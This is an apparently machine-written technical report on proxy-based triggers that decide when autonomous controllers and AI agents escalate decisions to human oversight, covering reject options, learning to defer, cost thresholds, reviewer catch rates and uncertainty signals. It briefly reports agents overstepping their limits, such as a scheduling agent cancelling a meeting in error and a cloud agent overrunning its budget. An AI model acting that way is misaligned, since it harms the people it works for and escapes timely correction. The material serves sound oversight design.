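# Proxy-based triggers for escalating autonomous system decisions to human oversight

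## What an escalation trigger is and where the idea came from

An escalation trigger is a rule for deciding, for each action, whether an autonomous system proceeds or hands the decision to a human. Engineers need such rules where a machine acts more often than people can check and some of its mistakes are serious, as with driverless cars, warehouse robots, power-grid controllers, and software agents that run commands or spend money. A proxy-based trigger uses a quantity that the system can compute easily when it makes the decision, because it cannot yet determine how much harm a mistake would cause.

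A driverless car arrives at a junction where the traffic light has lost power. It can treat the junction as an all-way stop and proceed, or stay put, which is safe for a minute but then starts to block the road. It can also send its camera view to a remote operator and wait for an instruction. Asking takes up the operator's time and delays everyone behind the car, and if a whole district has lost power, many cars may ask at once. Proceeding carries almost no risk if the car has read the junction correctly, but if it has overlooked a cyclist, it may kill them.

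The car is an *autonomous controller*, a system that chooses and carries out actions without a human approving each one. To *escalate* or *defer* a decision is to pass it to a human instead of acting on it. The *error cost* is the loss if the controller acts and is wrong, in the same units as the cost of human review. Since several errors are usually possible, the useful figure is the *expected error cost*, the sum of each possible error's probability times its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crossing carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision costing $500,000 and a 1 in 50 chance of a muddle with cross traffic costing $20. The expected error cost is $5 plus $0.40, or $5.40.

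Five stages lead from the camera image to the outcome:

- A *proxy signal*, such as the disagreement between two perception systems about whether the junction is clear, stands in for the unknown cost.
- A cost estimate converts that signal into an expected error cost.
- A *threshold* marks the value above which the car escalates.
- A human answers, and the share of escalated errors that the human recognises and stops is the *catch rate*.
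- A *fallback* settles what the car does while it waits, or if no answer comes.

The *trigger* is the whole rule that turns the signal into a choice to act or escalate. A *miss* is a harmful decision that the trigger lets through, and a *false alarm* is an escalated decision that the controller would have got right.

### Choosing what a human sees

The simplest arrangement is for a human to approve every decision, which works for one slow machine. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that detailed supervision may be feasible with one software agent but is not with hundreds, so overseers must allocate scarce attention. Universal approval can also become a formality. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe people whose job is to approve a decision the computer has already reached, which gives an essentially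 automated process "a veneer of human oversight". They also give an example of machinery that is too fast for human approval, automated fuel injector pumps, which engineers keep safe with limits built into the controller.

The next option is to set fixed rules by type of action. A software agent might read files freely but need permission to delete a database. The natural dividing line is whether anyone can undo the action, and Foster recommends that agents prefer reversible actions under uncertainty and need stronger justification for irreversible ones. People can inspect such rules before deployment, and nobody has to estimate anything. But types of action are coarse. Crossing a junction at four in the morning is the same type of action as crossing it when a school lets out. Manheim and Homewood add that fixed limits suffice without human oversight only if the designers have formalised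 every relevant scenario, which is routine for a pump but infeasible for a system whose context keeps changing.

The remaining option is to compute a score for each decision and escalate the cases that score badly. Online content moderation already works roughly this way. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which a model usually detects the obviously prohibited posts, and the ambiguous ones go to a person who can bring cultural context and common sense. The paper calls this workflow delegation and distinguishes it from assistance, where the model advises a human who always decides, and from combination, where a formula merges the two judgments. An escalation trigger is a tool for delegation. Its weakness is that the score alone determines which decisions reach a person. A designer can reduce this dependence by keeping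 a short list of actions that always need approval and scoring the rest.

### Before the action or after it

A score can also select cases for an auditor to review later, but this is a different safeguard from requiring approval before the system acts. An operator who must confirm before a car enters a junction can prevent a collision, while watching a recording afterwards can lead at most to compensation, a software fix or a change of policy.

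Manheim and Homewood build their terminology on this difference. They reserve "control" for operational measures that act before or during operation to prevent failures, and use "oversight" mainly for detection and remedy afterwards, or for governance. Alerts don't fit neatly into either category. In anomaly detection, nobody watches continuously, but a human receives an alert and can step in. They class this as preventive oversight and note that it depends on a control to intervene with.Raising a flag therefore prevents nothing unless some mechanism also holds the action back until the human responds. In Foster's example of this failure, an agent monitoring a cloud deployment detects an anomaly and starts buying computing resources, and the bill becomes visible only after the agent has overrun its budget.

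The classification depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a production line where human inspectors reject bad items. The inspectors can be described as overseers of an automated process or as part of a larger process that controls its own output. Manheim and Homewood accept either description as long as managers state what the inspection is for and how it achieves that. In this report, "human oversight" covers both kinds, and an escalation trigger belongs to the preventive kind.

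### Why the true cost is out of reach

In practice, the car needs a proxy because it can't work out what each choice would lead to. Foster explains this limit using Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that real decision-makers have limited information, time and computing power, and so look for a course of action that is good enough. Older planning programs searched within a model that engineers had written out in full, but a current software agent has to work out parts of the model as it acts, including what a tool will do and whether anyone can reverse the result.

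The same obstacle appears in the definition of *regret*, the difference in outcome between the best action available and the action taken. Foster writes it as V* − V<sup>π</sup>, the value of an optimal policy with full information minus the value of the agent's own policy. If V* were available to a controller at the moment of decision, the controller could choose the best action without human help. Even in hindsight, only the outcome of the action taken is visible, so if the car waits, nobody learns what would have happened if it had crossed.

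Foster also observes that an agent is always deciding how much computation, money and human attention to use in making a decision, and how much risk to accept. A perfect estimate of how serious an error would be is useless at a junction if it takes ten minutes. So the designer settles for a measure that the controller can compute immediately and that has tended to rise and fall with the seriousness of errors in past cases.

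### Reading machines and the reject option

The idea began with machines that read printed characters. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published a design for recognising magnetic-ink numerals on business documents such as cheques. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints that paper and its 1970 sequel. VisionBib's bibliography *General Character Recognition Issues* lists the 1957 paper as the first to introduce rejection into classification. Chow's machine could reject a character instead of identifying it. He weighted each outcome by how bad its consequences were, with a misreading normally far worse than a rejection and a rejection worse than a correct reading. Different misreadings could have different weights, since taking a four for an asterisk may do less harm than taking it for a nine. The best machine picks the output with the lowest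 expected weight.

That calculation requires the probability of the observed signal under every possible character, and Chow conceded that the optimal system might often be too expensive to build. The 1957 paper also mentions a cruder test, in which the machine compares its two strongest matches and rejects the character if the second comes within a set fraction of the first. This test is recognisably a proxy signal with a threshold, although it measures only ambiguity and not how serious a mistake would be.

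By 1970 Chow had stated explicitly that rejected characters go to "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection", and had worked out the tradeoff between errors and rejections. The rule is to reject when the probability of the most likely character falls below 1 − *t*, where *t* is the penalty for a rejection on a scale from zero for a correct reading to one for an error. In one of Chow's examples, two classes are equally common. Measurements from class one are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those from class two evenly between 0.5 and 2.5, so only measurements between 0.5 and 1 are ambiguous. A machine that never rejects assigns all of these to class one and misreads one-eighth of all patterns. To avoid those errors it must reject everything in the ambiguous range, which holds three-eighths of all patterns. A human therefore inspects three patterns for every error avoided,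 and the machine would have read two of the three correctly. Such false alarms occur even when every probability is exact, so they don't show that a trigger is badly built.

In practice the probabilities are estimates, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when those estimates contain errors. The rule also doesn't account for the inspector, because it assigns the same penalty to every rejection regardless of who handles the rejected item or how well they do it.

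### The user's attention and the user's silence

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described how software might share the initiative with its user. His main example was LookOut, a scheduling program that had to judge from uncertain evidence whether a user wanted help arranging a meeting. Acting on a wrong guess would annoy the user, and so would failing to help when help was wanted. According to a Knowt study guide of the same title, the program compares the expected utility of acting, doing nothing, and opening a dialog, which yields two cut-off probabilities. It does nothing below the lower one, acts above the upper one, and asks the user in between. The more annoying the question, the narrower the middle range. This scheme treats an interruption as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks, which Chow's fixed penalty for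 a rejection had not captured.

Both schemes assume that someone will respond. Researchers working on *adjustable autonomy*, in which a system varies how much it decides for itself, dropped that assumption. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reviewed earlier triggers for handing over control: when the expected utility favoured it, when uncertainty was high, when an error could do serious harm, or when the agent lacked the ability to decide. With nearly all of these triggers, the system handed over control once and then waited. Scerri and colleagues had tried something similar in Electric Elves, a system at the University of Southern California in which each researcher had a software agent, Friday, that rescheduled meetings and volunteered its user for presentations.

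The first version used its users' answers to learn when to ask them. When a user did not reply, Friday waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. After one time-out, an agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting by mistake. Another agent delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because it was correctly applying a learned rule that did not account for the annoyance to everyone else.

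Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a planned sequence. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide before the decision passes to the agent. Another type of step, D, gains time but causes some disruption, for instance by postponing the meeting once by 15 minutes. The value of H(5)A is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of a reply at each moment before the deadline and of no reply by then. If the human replies in time, the outcome is worth the quality of the human's decision minus the harm caused by waiting until the reply. If not, it is worth the quality of the agent's decision minus the harm caused by the full wait. Because the calculation now includes the agent's fallback decision, an agent has reason to gain more time if it decides badly alone, and little reason to ask if it decides nearly as well as its user.

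The group ran this version around the clock for months, over many thousands of decisions, and reported that it behaved sensibly. That is good evidence for planning for silence in advance, although the worst outcome in this setting was a missed meeting. Users still wanted certain decisions always referred to them, so the designers added fixed constraints on top of the calculation.

### Learning to defer

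The reject option did not account for how well the human decides. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) addressed this in *Predict Responsibly*, calling their approach *learning to defer*. In their example, a model that detects melanoma can pass a case to a doctor. The model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so a reject rule would pass those cases on, which makes the outcome worse if the doctor is even poorer at recognising them. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty for rejection with the loss that the human's decision would incur on that case, and proved that the older reject option is the special case in which the human's loss is constant. The quantity that matters is the *intervention value*, which is how much better the expected outcome is if a human steps in than if the controller continues. Their experiments used simulated decision-makers, some biased or inconsistent.

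Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the simplest form of the rule. If all errors are equally bad and consulting the expert has no downside, the model should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. They also showed how to train for this by treating "defer" as one more label, with a training objective whose optimum matches the rule. Training the model and the deferral rule together matters most when the model is simple. In one constructed example, an expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly. A linear classifier trained alone on both groups fits neither, whereas joint training leaves the larger group to the expert, so the classifier only has to fit the smaller one. Later work, much of it cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), extends the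 method to several experts, to conditions that shift over time and to control over how much work each expert receives.

In the basic formulation, the expert answers at once, so the problem of unanswered requests in Electric Elves does not arise. Knowing when to defer is a deeper difficulty. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the deferral rule must be accurate enough to locate the cases where the human is the better judge, and that the accuracy required increases with the human's expertise. They conclude that this accuracy becomes unattainable when the human relies on information that the system cannot observe. For example, if a remote operator has just spoken to the police about the dark junction, the car has good reason to ask the operator but cannot detect that reason with its own sensors.

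## When asking a human is worth the cost

Suppose a controller at a waterworks is about to change the speed of a pump. Call the probability that the change is a mistake *p*, the cost of a mistake *C*, and the cost of an engineer's time to check it *c*. Assume for now that the engineer answers at once and is always right. Asking then costs *c* whether or not the change was a mistake. Acting alone costs nothing if the change is right and *C* if it is wrong, which averages out at *pC*. So the controller should escalate when

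*pC* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*C*.

Suppose a human check costs $5 and a mistake costs $500. The check is worth its cost when the chance of a mistake is above 1%. A change with a 0.5% chance of being wrong has an expected error cost of $2.50, too little to justify a $5 check. At a 3% chance, the expected error cost is $15, so the check is justified.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, state the same rule in terms of confidence. A controller that is wrong with probability *p* is right with probability 1 − *p*, so it should escalate when its confidence falls below 1 − *c*/*C*, or 99% for the pump. This is Chow's reject rule with the rejection penalty *t* equal to *c*/*C*. They prove that no other threshold does as well: a higher one buys checks that cost more than they save, and a lower one skips checks worth having. (The eight language models they tested had implicit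 thresholds that differed widely, even within one model family.)

The proof assumes calibrated probabilities. A controller that overstates its confidence by a fixed amount effectively lowers its threshold by that amount, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that expected cost rises with the size of the bias, in either direction. Small biases matter a great deal when mistakes are expensive relative to checks. A pump controller that is two percentage points overconfident acts alone until the true chance of a mistake passes 3%, accepting expected losses of up to $15 to save $5. One that is two points underconfident never reports more than 98% confidence, so it escalates every change.

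### Reviewers who miss errors or answer late

Real reviewers let some errors through. If the catch rate is *r*, escalating leaves a fraction 1 − *r* of the expected error cost in place, so it costs *c* + (1 − *r*)*pC*. That is less than *pC* only when *rpC* > *c*, which gives

*p* > *c*/(*rC*).

| Engineer's catch rate | Escalate when *p* exceeds | Net gain from asking at *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
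| 1 | 1% | $20.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.25% | $15.00 |
| 0.136 | about 7.4% | −$1.60 |

The bottom row is plausible. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), the human detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate AI agents' errors in three experiments.

A weak reviewer is worth consulting less often, even though a system with a weak reviewer is more dangerous, because the check costs $5 whoever makes it. At a 5% chance of a mistake, this engineer removes only $3.40 of the $25 expected loss. The pump therefore acts alone on changes with an expected error cost of up to about $37, compared with $5 if the engineer were perfect. Even when it does escalate, at a 10% chance of a mistake, $43.20 of the $50 expected loss remains.

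The operator therefore has to reduce the risk some other way, perhaps with a better controller, a clearer display for the engineer, or a relief valve that limits the damage. If the valve lowers the cost of a mistake to $100, a change with a 7% chance of being wrong has an expected error cost of $7 instead of $35.

Reviewers also sometimes spoil a correct decision, which a catch rate ignores. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for this by giving reviewed items a fixed residual error rate, whatever the machine's chance of being wrong. The threshold for *p* becomes that residual rate plus *c*/*C*. An engineer who leaves 2% of reviewed changes wrong would raise the pump's threshold to 3%. If the two terms add up to 1 or more, review is never justified.

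*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) derives a related break-even point. Its classifier uses weather and river-flow data to identify days when the Columbia River is warm enough to stress salmon. Review makes the final decisions more accurate only if the reviewer is right more often than the classifier on the escalated days. The break-even accuracy was about 93%, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would have made the decisions less accurate.

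Waiting has a cost too. If the delay costs *d*, escalating costs *c* + *d* + (1 − *r*)*pC*, and the rule becomes

*p* > (*c* + *d*)/(*rC*).

With a catch rate of 0.8 and $3 of lost pumping during the wait, the pump's threshold is 2%. The loss during the wait, *d*, depends on the fallback. A pump that holds its speed may lose almost nothing, unlike the car at the dark junction.

Whether asking is worth the cost also depends on how many other decisions are waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats expert capacity as limited, so the cost of deferral changes with the state of the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) prices reviewer time by the delay that each extra minute of review adds to other tasks. Reviewers in that model skip items whose perceived risk falls below a threshold, and the price must match the congestion that reviewing at that price creates. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) adds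 that reviewers become less reliable as escalations accumulate. Escalating too often therefore raises *d* and lowers *r*, and both changes raise the threshold the trigger should use. The designer has to find a threshold and an escalation rate that are consistent with each other.

### When mistakes differ in cost

So far every mistake has cost $500. Suppose instead that the pump controller faces two decisions with different stakes. A small speed adjustment has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would waste $20 of electricity. Opening a valve into a nearly full tank has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would cause a $50,000 flood. With a 1% probability threshold, the controller escalates the adjustment, where the expected error cost is 40 cents, but not the valve decision, where it is $50.

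Lowering the probability threshold to catch the valve would also escalate many trivial adjustments, because the correct threshold, *c*/*C*, differs for each decision, at 25% for the adjustment and 0.01% for the valve. A threshold on expected error cost can be the same for both. With a perfect engineer, the controller should escalate any decision whose expected error cost exceeds $5. If the engineer is imperfect or slow, the threshold becomes (*c* + *d*)/*r*, which still applies to every decision as long as the check, the delay and the catch rate don't vary. However, the controller needs an estimate of *C* for each decision, which is a separate problem.

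Probability thresholds can differ widely within a single task, as the river classifier shows. Yu and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that missing a warm day costs as much as 100 reviews and wrongly declaring one costs as much as 3. When the classifier declares a day safe, the only possible mistake is missing a warm day, so calling a perfect reviewer is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 1%. When it declares a day warm, the threshold is 33.3%. If reviewers have time for only a fixed number of cases, they should take those with the largest expected saving, which is the expected error cost minus the full cost of review. Each additional case then saves no more than the one before.

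Using the correct rule doesn't guarantee a better result. When Yu and colleagues applied the rule to an error estimate built from six signals, the average loss was 0.567 review units per day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's simpler rule based on the classifier's confidence. The six-signal estimate was slightly better at ranking days by their chance of error. But the rule also needed the estimate to place each day correctly above or below the 1% threshold, and it was trained on only 1,195 examples. It sent 44% of days to review, while Chow's rule sent 31%.

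### Decisions that come in sequences

A controller rarely makes just one decision. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, extend the accounting to whole workflows, using a multinational company's purchasing records, which contain about 1.6 million events in 251,734 cases. Their expected cost per case is

*c*<sub>A</sub>*N* + (*c*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>)*E* + *λM*,

where *N* is the expected number of decisions, *E* the number escalated, and *M* the number of mistakes made without escalation. An automated decision costs *c*<sub>A</sub>, an escalated one *c*<sub>H</sub>, and each mistake incurs a penalty *λ*. Escalating one more decision adds *c*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub> and avoids an expected penalty of *λp*. If it changes nothing else in the workflow, the best policy is to apply the pump's rule at every step, with *λ* in place of *C*.

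The trigger they tested did not calculate this. It escalated when the records held fewer than 50 examples of the current situation, when the sums involved were large, or when past cases had continued in too many different ways. They measured that last quantity as entropy, in bits, and varied its limit. A simulated agent learned from the earlier 80% of cases and then worked through the rest:

| Entropy limit | Escalations per case | Cases completed safely |
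|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% |
| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% |

Tightening the limit from 2.0 to 1.5 bits adds 0.76 escalations per case and lets the system complete six more cases per hundred safely. That is about 13 escalations for each additional safe case, or $63 at $5 per escalation, which a company can compare with the cost of a botched purchase. The comparison is rough because "safely" means only that each unescalated step matched what happened next in the historical record. The figures also count every escalated step as correct, which assumes that the human never makes a mistake.

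The same records show why a rate per decision is a poor measure of oversight across a whole job. On the full log, a limit of 1.5 bits left 53.3% of decisions to the agent, but only 7.1% of cases ran from start to finish without an escalation. A few common steps account for much of the gap. The 33 situations between the 1.5-bit and 2.0-bit limits made up 13.4% of the later decisions but occurred in 69.1% of the later cases, so relaxing the trigger at those steps changes the oversight of most purchases.

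Adding up costs in this way works only if one mistake doesn't make the next more likely or more harmful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives a simple model of what happens when it does. Let *a* be the share of actions without review, *c* the cost of one review, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* a measure of how strongly unreviewed mistakes make one another worse. The cost per action is *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*). If *β* is zero and *h* is 80% of *c*, the operator should review nothing. If *β* is 1.5 and *h* is unchanged, the best policy leaves only about 8% of actions unreviewed. The book acknowledges that nobody has measured *β* in a real deployment, so the model shows only how much the best policy could depend on it.

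There is some evidence on the narrower question of whether earlier incidents predict later ones. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of forecast for errors by AI agents. One used only the context of the task, and the other also used the agent's recent errors, giving them less weight as they aged. In 78 held-out coding sessions containing 52 errors, the forecast with error history predicted the timing of errors better by 10.0 units of log-likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), a modest gain of about 0.19 per error. Error history also improved forecasts of execution failures in 950 runs of a separate agent benchmark.

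The coding result is fragile. Only 23 of the 52 errors followed an earlier one in the same session, and on a previous, smaller test set the interval for the timing gain included zero. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that errors may cluster because a hard task can produce many of them without any one causing the next. A trigger can still raise *p* after a recent error, whatever the cause. But if the task is the cause, correcting the first error won't prevent the second, and early intervention is worth less than the clustering suggests.

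One delegation model assumes that checking makes incidents less likely to trigger others. It chooses between two modes of working, one directed by a human with AI assistance and the other autonomous, rather than judging each action. It weighs the quality and progress of the project against running costs, the effort of checking, instability, and a penalty for each handover. In simulations, raising the strength with which incidents triggered others from half its baseline value to the full value increased the human's share of the time from 0.9% to 46.4% when the AI started in control. Raising the human's fixed cost from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline cut that share from 76.0% to 13.7%, and incidents became more frequent.

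Both responses agree with the single-decision rule, under which a controller asks more when *p* rises and less when *c* rises. That rule doesn't account for the handover fee. Quadrupling the fee slightly reduced human time when the AI started in control, but raised it from 58% to 82% when the human started in control. When the fee is high, the risk that justifies a human taking control is higher than the risk at which a human already in control should give it back.

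### Asking early or late

When the system asks also matters. Suppose a speed change has a 0.8% chance of being wrong and the immediate damage would be $500. The expected error cost is $4, so the pump acts alone. If a wrong speed left running overnight would also crack a pipe, bringing the total damage to $2,000, the expected error cost is $16, and an engineer who checks the pump in the morning can't undo the damage. *C* has to include every consequence of the mistake that later review could not reverse.

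*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) describes a method that, at each step, compares handing over to a human now with letting the machine take one more step. Both options allow for later handovers. The method subtracts a penalty for deferring, and hands over when the probability that deferring now is better passes a set level. It can therefore hand a patient's treatment to a doctor before anything has visibly gone wrong, if another step on the machine's plan would probably leave the patient worse off in the long run.

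*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) supplied missing information to AI agents at controlled points in more than 6,000 runs and found that timing had a large effect. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value once the agent was 10% of the way through the task, while clarifying the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, any kind of clarification left the agent doing worse than if it had never asked. These experiments dealt with gaps in the agent's instructions, but a human who vetoes a single dangerous command may still be useful at the last moment.

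If the next pressure reading would expose a wrong speed before it did much damage, the controller can wait and ask only if the reading looks bad. The controller may also correct its own mistake. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied 1,403 errors by AI agents on computer and web tasks, and recommend intervening first in those the agent is unlikely to recover from. If the controller has a chance *s* of fixing its mistake before any harm occurs, *p* shrinks to *p*(1 − *s*). For a change with a 2% chance of being wrong and a 60% chance of being corrected in time if it is, that gives 0.8%, which is below the 1% threshold.

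An interruption can also do damage. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested a critic model that stepped in when it predicted that an agent would fail at answering questions. The agent succeeded 57% of the time when left alone and 54% with the critic at its best setting. Forbidding interventions before the sixth step worked about as well as the best versions of the critic. The interventions came from software, so the size of the loss may not carry over to human reviewers, but *d* should include the harm from disruption as well as the harm from waiting. The case for asking early is strongest when a mistake spreads, can't be reversed, and is unlikely to be noticed otherwise.

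### Harms that should not have a price

All of this assumes that someone can put a figure on *C*. One good reason to object is that the operator who sets the figure often doesn't bear the loss. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that misreads a supplier's web page and repeats the bad order until somebody stops it. The orders affect other suppliers, competitors and perhaps workers who depend on the product, none of whom agreed to let an agent do the purchasing. In principle *C* can include their losses, but only if records allow someone to trace the harm to the agent's action.

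Another objection is that minimising total loss ignores who suffers, even if *C* includes every loss. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that efficiency does not measure distribution. Suppose the waterworks measures *C* by damage to property, and the same flood would cost $500 in a poor district and $5,000 in a rich one. With a $5 check, the rule allows a 1% chance of flooding the poor district but only a 0.1% chance of flooding the rich one. Many people also think that some harms, such as a death, should never be traded for savings in an engineer's time, however large.

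The usual defence of pricing errors is that any threshold for escalation already implies a price. Engineers' time is limited, and a manager who escalates at a 0.01% chance of error, when a check costs $5, is treating the error as a $50,000 loss, even if nobody has written that down. Setting an infinite price doesn't solve the problem either. Almost every action has some tiny chance of killing someone, so the controller would have to ask about everything, and the rule would no longer distinguish a dangerous decision from a routine one.

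A more workable answer is to place hard limits above the cost rule. Darapaneni and colleagues minimise cost subject to legal constraints, which require full human review of certain actions, such as decisions with legal effect on a person, "regardless of cost". The cost rule then allocates the remaining review time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar layered arrangement in OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator, which asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk operations. Yan and colleagues likewise treat restricted permissions and separated environments as the first line of defence, and note that a critical incident may need an immediate override outside their model.

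Requiring approval is a much weaker limit than blocking an action. An engineer with a catch rate of 0.136 would approve about 86% of the pump controller's mistakes. If a burst main could kill someone, the waterworks needs a pressure cut-off that neither the controller nor the engineer can switch off from the control room. The cut-off will sometimes stop a harmless change, and Darapaneni and colleagues expect organisations to lobby against constraints that cost them money in this way. The cost rule can't determine how many of these stoppages are acceptable, so whoever sets the limit has to decide.

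## The cheap signals a controller can compute

The cost rule requires the probability of a mistake and its severity, but the controller has neither value when it decides. It has its sensor readings or logs, its model's output, and the action it is about to take. Designers have built eight families of proxy signals from these. Most relate to the probability of a mistake, but physical margins and properties of the action relate more to its severity.

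| Family | What goes in | Extra work per decision |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | The probability of each possible output | Almost none |
| Disagreement | Several answers to the same input | One more model run per answer |
| Distance from the training data | The model's internal representation of the input, and stored examples | A comparison with the stored examples |
| Physical margins | Positions, speeds, loads and limits | A little arithmetic |
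| Properties of the action | The command and its arguments | A table lookup or a count |
| Signs of trouble in the run | The log so far | A counter |
| A separate classifier | The model's internal state or the proposed action | From under a millisecond to a full model run |
| Stated confidence | The model's text | One more line of output |

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) sorted 120 papers on language models and the agents built on them by where the uncertainty comes from, how a method estimates or uses it, and at what stage of the agent's work the method applies. The sources they identify are ambiguous requests, missing knowledge, unreliable tools and surroundings, early errors that later steps inherit, and errors that one agent passes to another. The remedy depends on the source. A user can clear up an ambiguous request but may not know a fact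 that the model lacks, and examining the model alone will not reveal that a tool returns bad data. Eighteen of the papers apply repeated sampling to document retrieval, but only two apply it to tool use, where an agent's mistakes have direct effects.

### The model's own probabilities

Many controllers contain a classifier that gives each possible label a probability. Suppose the car at the dark junction has to judge whether its path is clear, and its classifier produces these (invented) outputs for three camera frames:

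| Frame | Clear | Cyclist | Vehicle | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

The *margin* is the gap between the two highest probabilities. *Entropy* measures how widely the probability is spread over all the labels:

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>.

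Entropy is zero when one label has probability 1, and with three labels it can reach 1.58 bits, when all are equally likely. Both scores rank frame A as the safest. They rank the other two differently, because B has the smaller margin and C has the higher entropy. But the car should stay put for either a cyclist or a vehicle, so both frames carry the same 50% risk. Either score can reflect uncertainty that doesn't affect the decision.

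A language model writes a command as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability. *Perplexity* averages these over a string of *L* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*L*) Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>).

It equals 1 when every token was certain and rises as the tokens become less probable. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) use its logarithm in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* to decide when a small model should hand a step to a larger one. They point out that it is a by-product of generating the text and requires no extra computation.

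Averaging can hide a single doubtful token in a long command. Suppose a software agent writes a deletion command of four tokens, three with probability 0.9 and one, the folder name, with probability 0.1. The perplexity is 1.92, compared with 1.11 if all four had probability 0.9. In a 40-token command where the folder name again has probability 0.1 and every other token 0.9, the perplexity is only 1.17. Adding up the logarithms instead of averaging them avoids this dilution, but it makes long commands look risky merely because they are long. A designer can also score a critical argument by itself.

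All these scores detect hesitation between outputs, so they miss any error to which the model gives a high probability. Their scale can also be unrelated to the chance of success. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (Paul, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a controller set up a language model for each task by choosing from 729 combinations of settings such as prompt style, memory and number of checks. The controller's confidence was the probability it gave to the combination it chose. After 60 tasks per run it had learned little about which combinations were better, so its confidence was near 1/729, or 0.0014, even though about 60% of the tasks succeeded.

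Paul grouped the tasks by confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's average confidence and its success rate, which gave a calibration error of 0.607. A trigger that escalated whenever confidence fell below 50% would have escalated every task. The confidence measures how strongly the controller preferred one setup to 728 others, not how likely the task was to succeed. Paul suggests rescaling it on held-out tasks, or using the gap in estimated value between the two best setups, but tested neither. Rescaling would correct the average confidence, but it could not help a trigger choose which tasks to escalate if the controller's preference carries no information about which will fail.

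### Disagreement among copies and samples

When a single classifier gives "clear" a probability of 0.6, the scene may be ambiguous, or the classifier may lack the training to interpret a plain one. An *ensemble*, a set of models trained separately for the same job, can help distinguish these cases. Suppose five models each give "clear" a probability of 0.6 for one frame, while for another frame three give it 0.98 and two give it 0.03. The average is 0.6 for both frames, and the entropy of that average is 0.97 bits. In the first frame, each model's own entropy is also 0.97 bits, so disagreement adds nothing. In the second, the models' own entropies average only 0.16 bits. The remaining 0.81 bits measure the disagreement between models, which suggests that their training did not determine the answer for that frame.

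Running five models takes roughly five times as much computation as running one. *Monte Carlo dropout* imitates an ensemble with a single network, running it many times with random parts switched off. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) tested whether such methods improve on simple probabilities when a robot uses the score to decide whether to act or fall back. Their classifier recognised human activities from video and wearable sensors, with accuracies of about 46%, 63.5% and 96.5% on three datasets. They compared seven scores: four calculated directly from the output probabilities, including entropy and margin; two from 30 runs with dropout; and one from an ensemble of three models.

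On the middle dataset, EGO4D, the rank correlation between score and error was between 0.26 and 0.30 for all seven scores. Because an error is a yes-or-no event, even a perfect ranking would reach a correlation of only about 0.83 at this error rate. When one wrong and one right prediction are drawn at random, entropy is higher for the wrong one about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance.

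Gaus and colleagues found that the choice of score had little effect on the robot's decisions. When they set the thresholds so that the robot acted equally often with each score, its decisions matched those based on entropy at least 97.8% of the time. The choice of threshold mattered much more. Acting on only the most confident 10% of predictions cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%, while switching from entropy to margin changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In a simple simulation of a robot steering through a passage, the collision rate rose from 7% to 35% as the robot acted alone more often.

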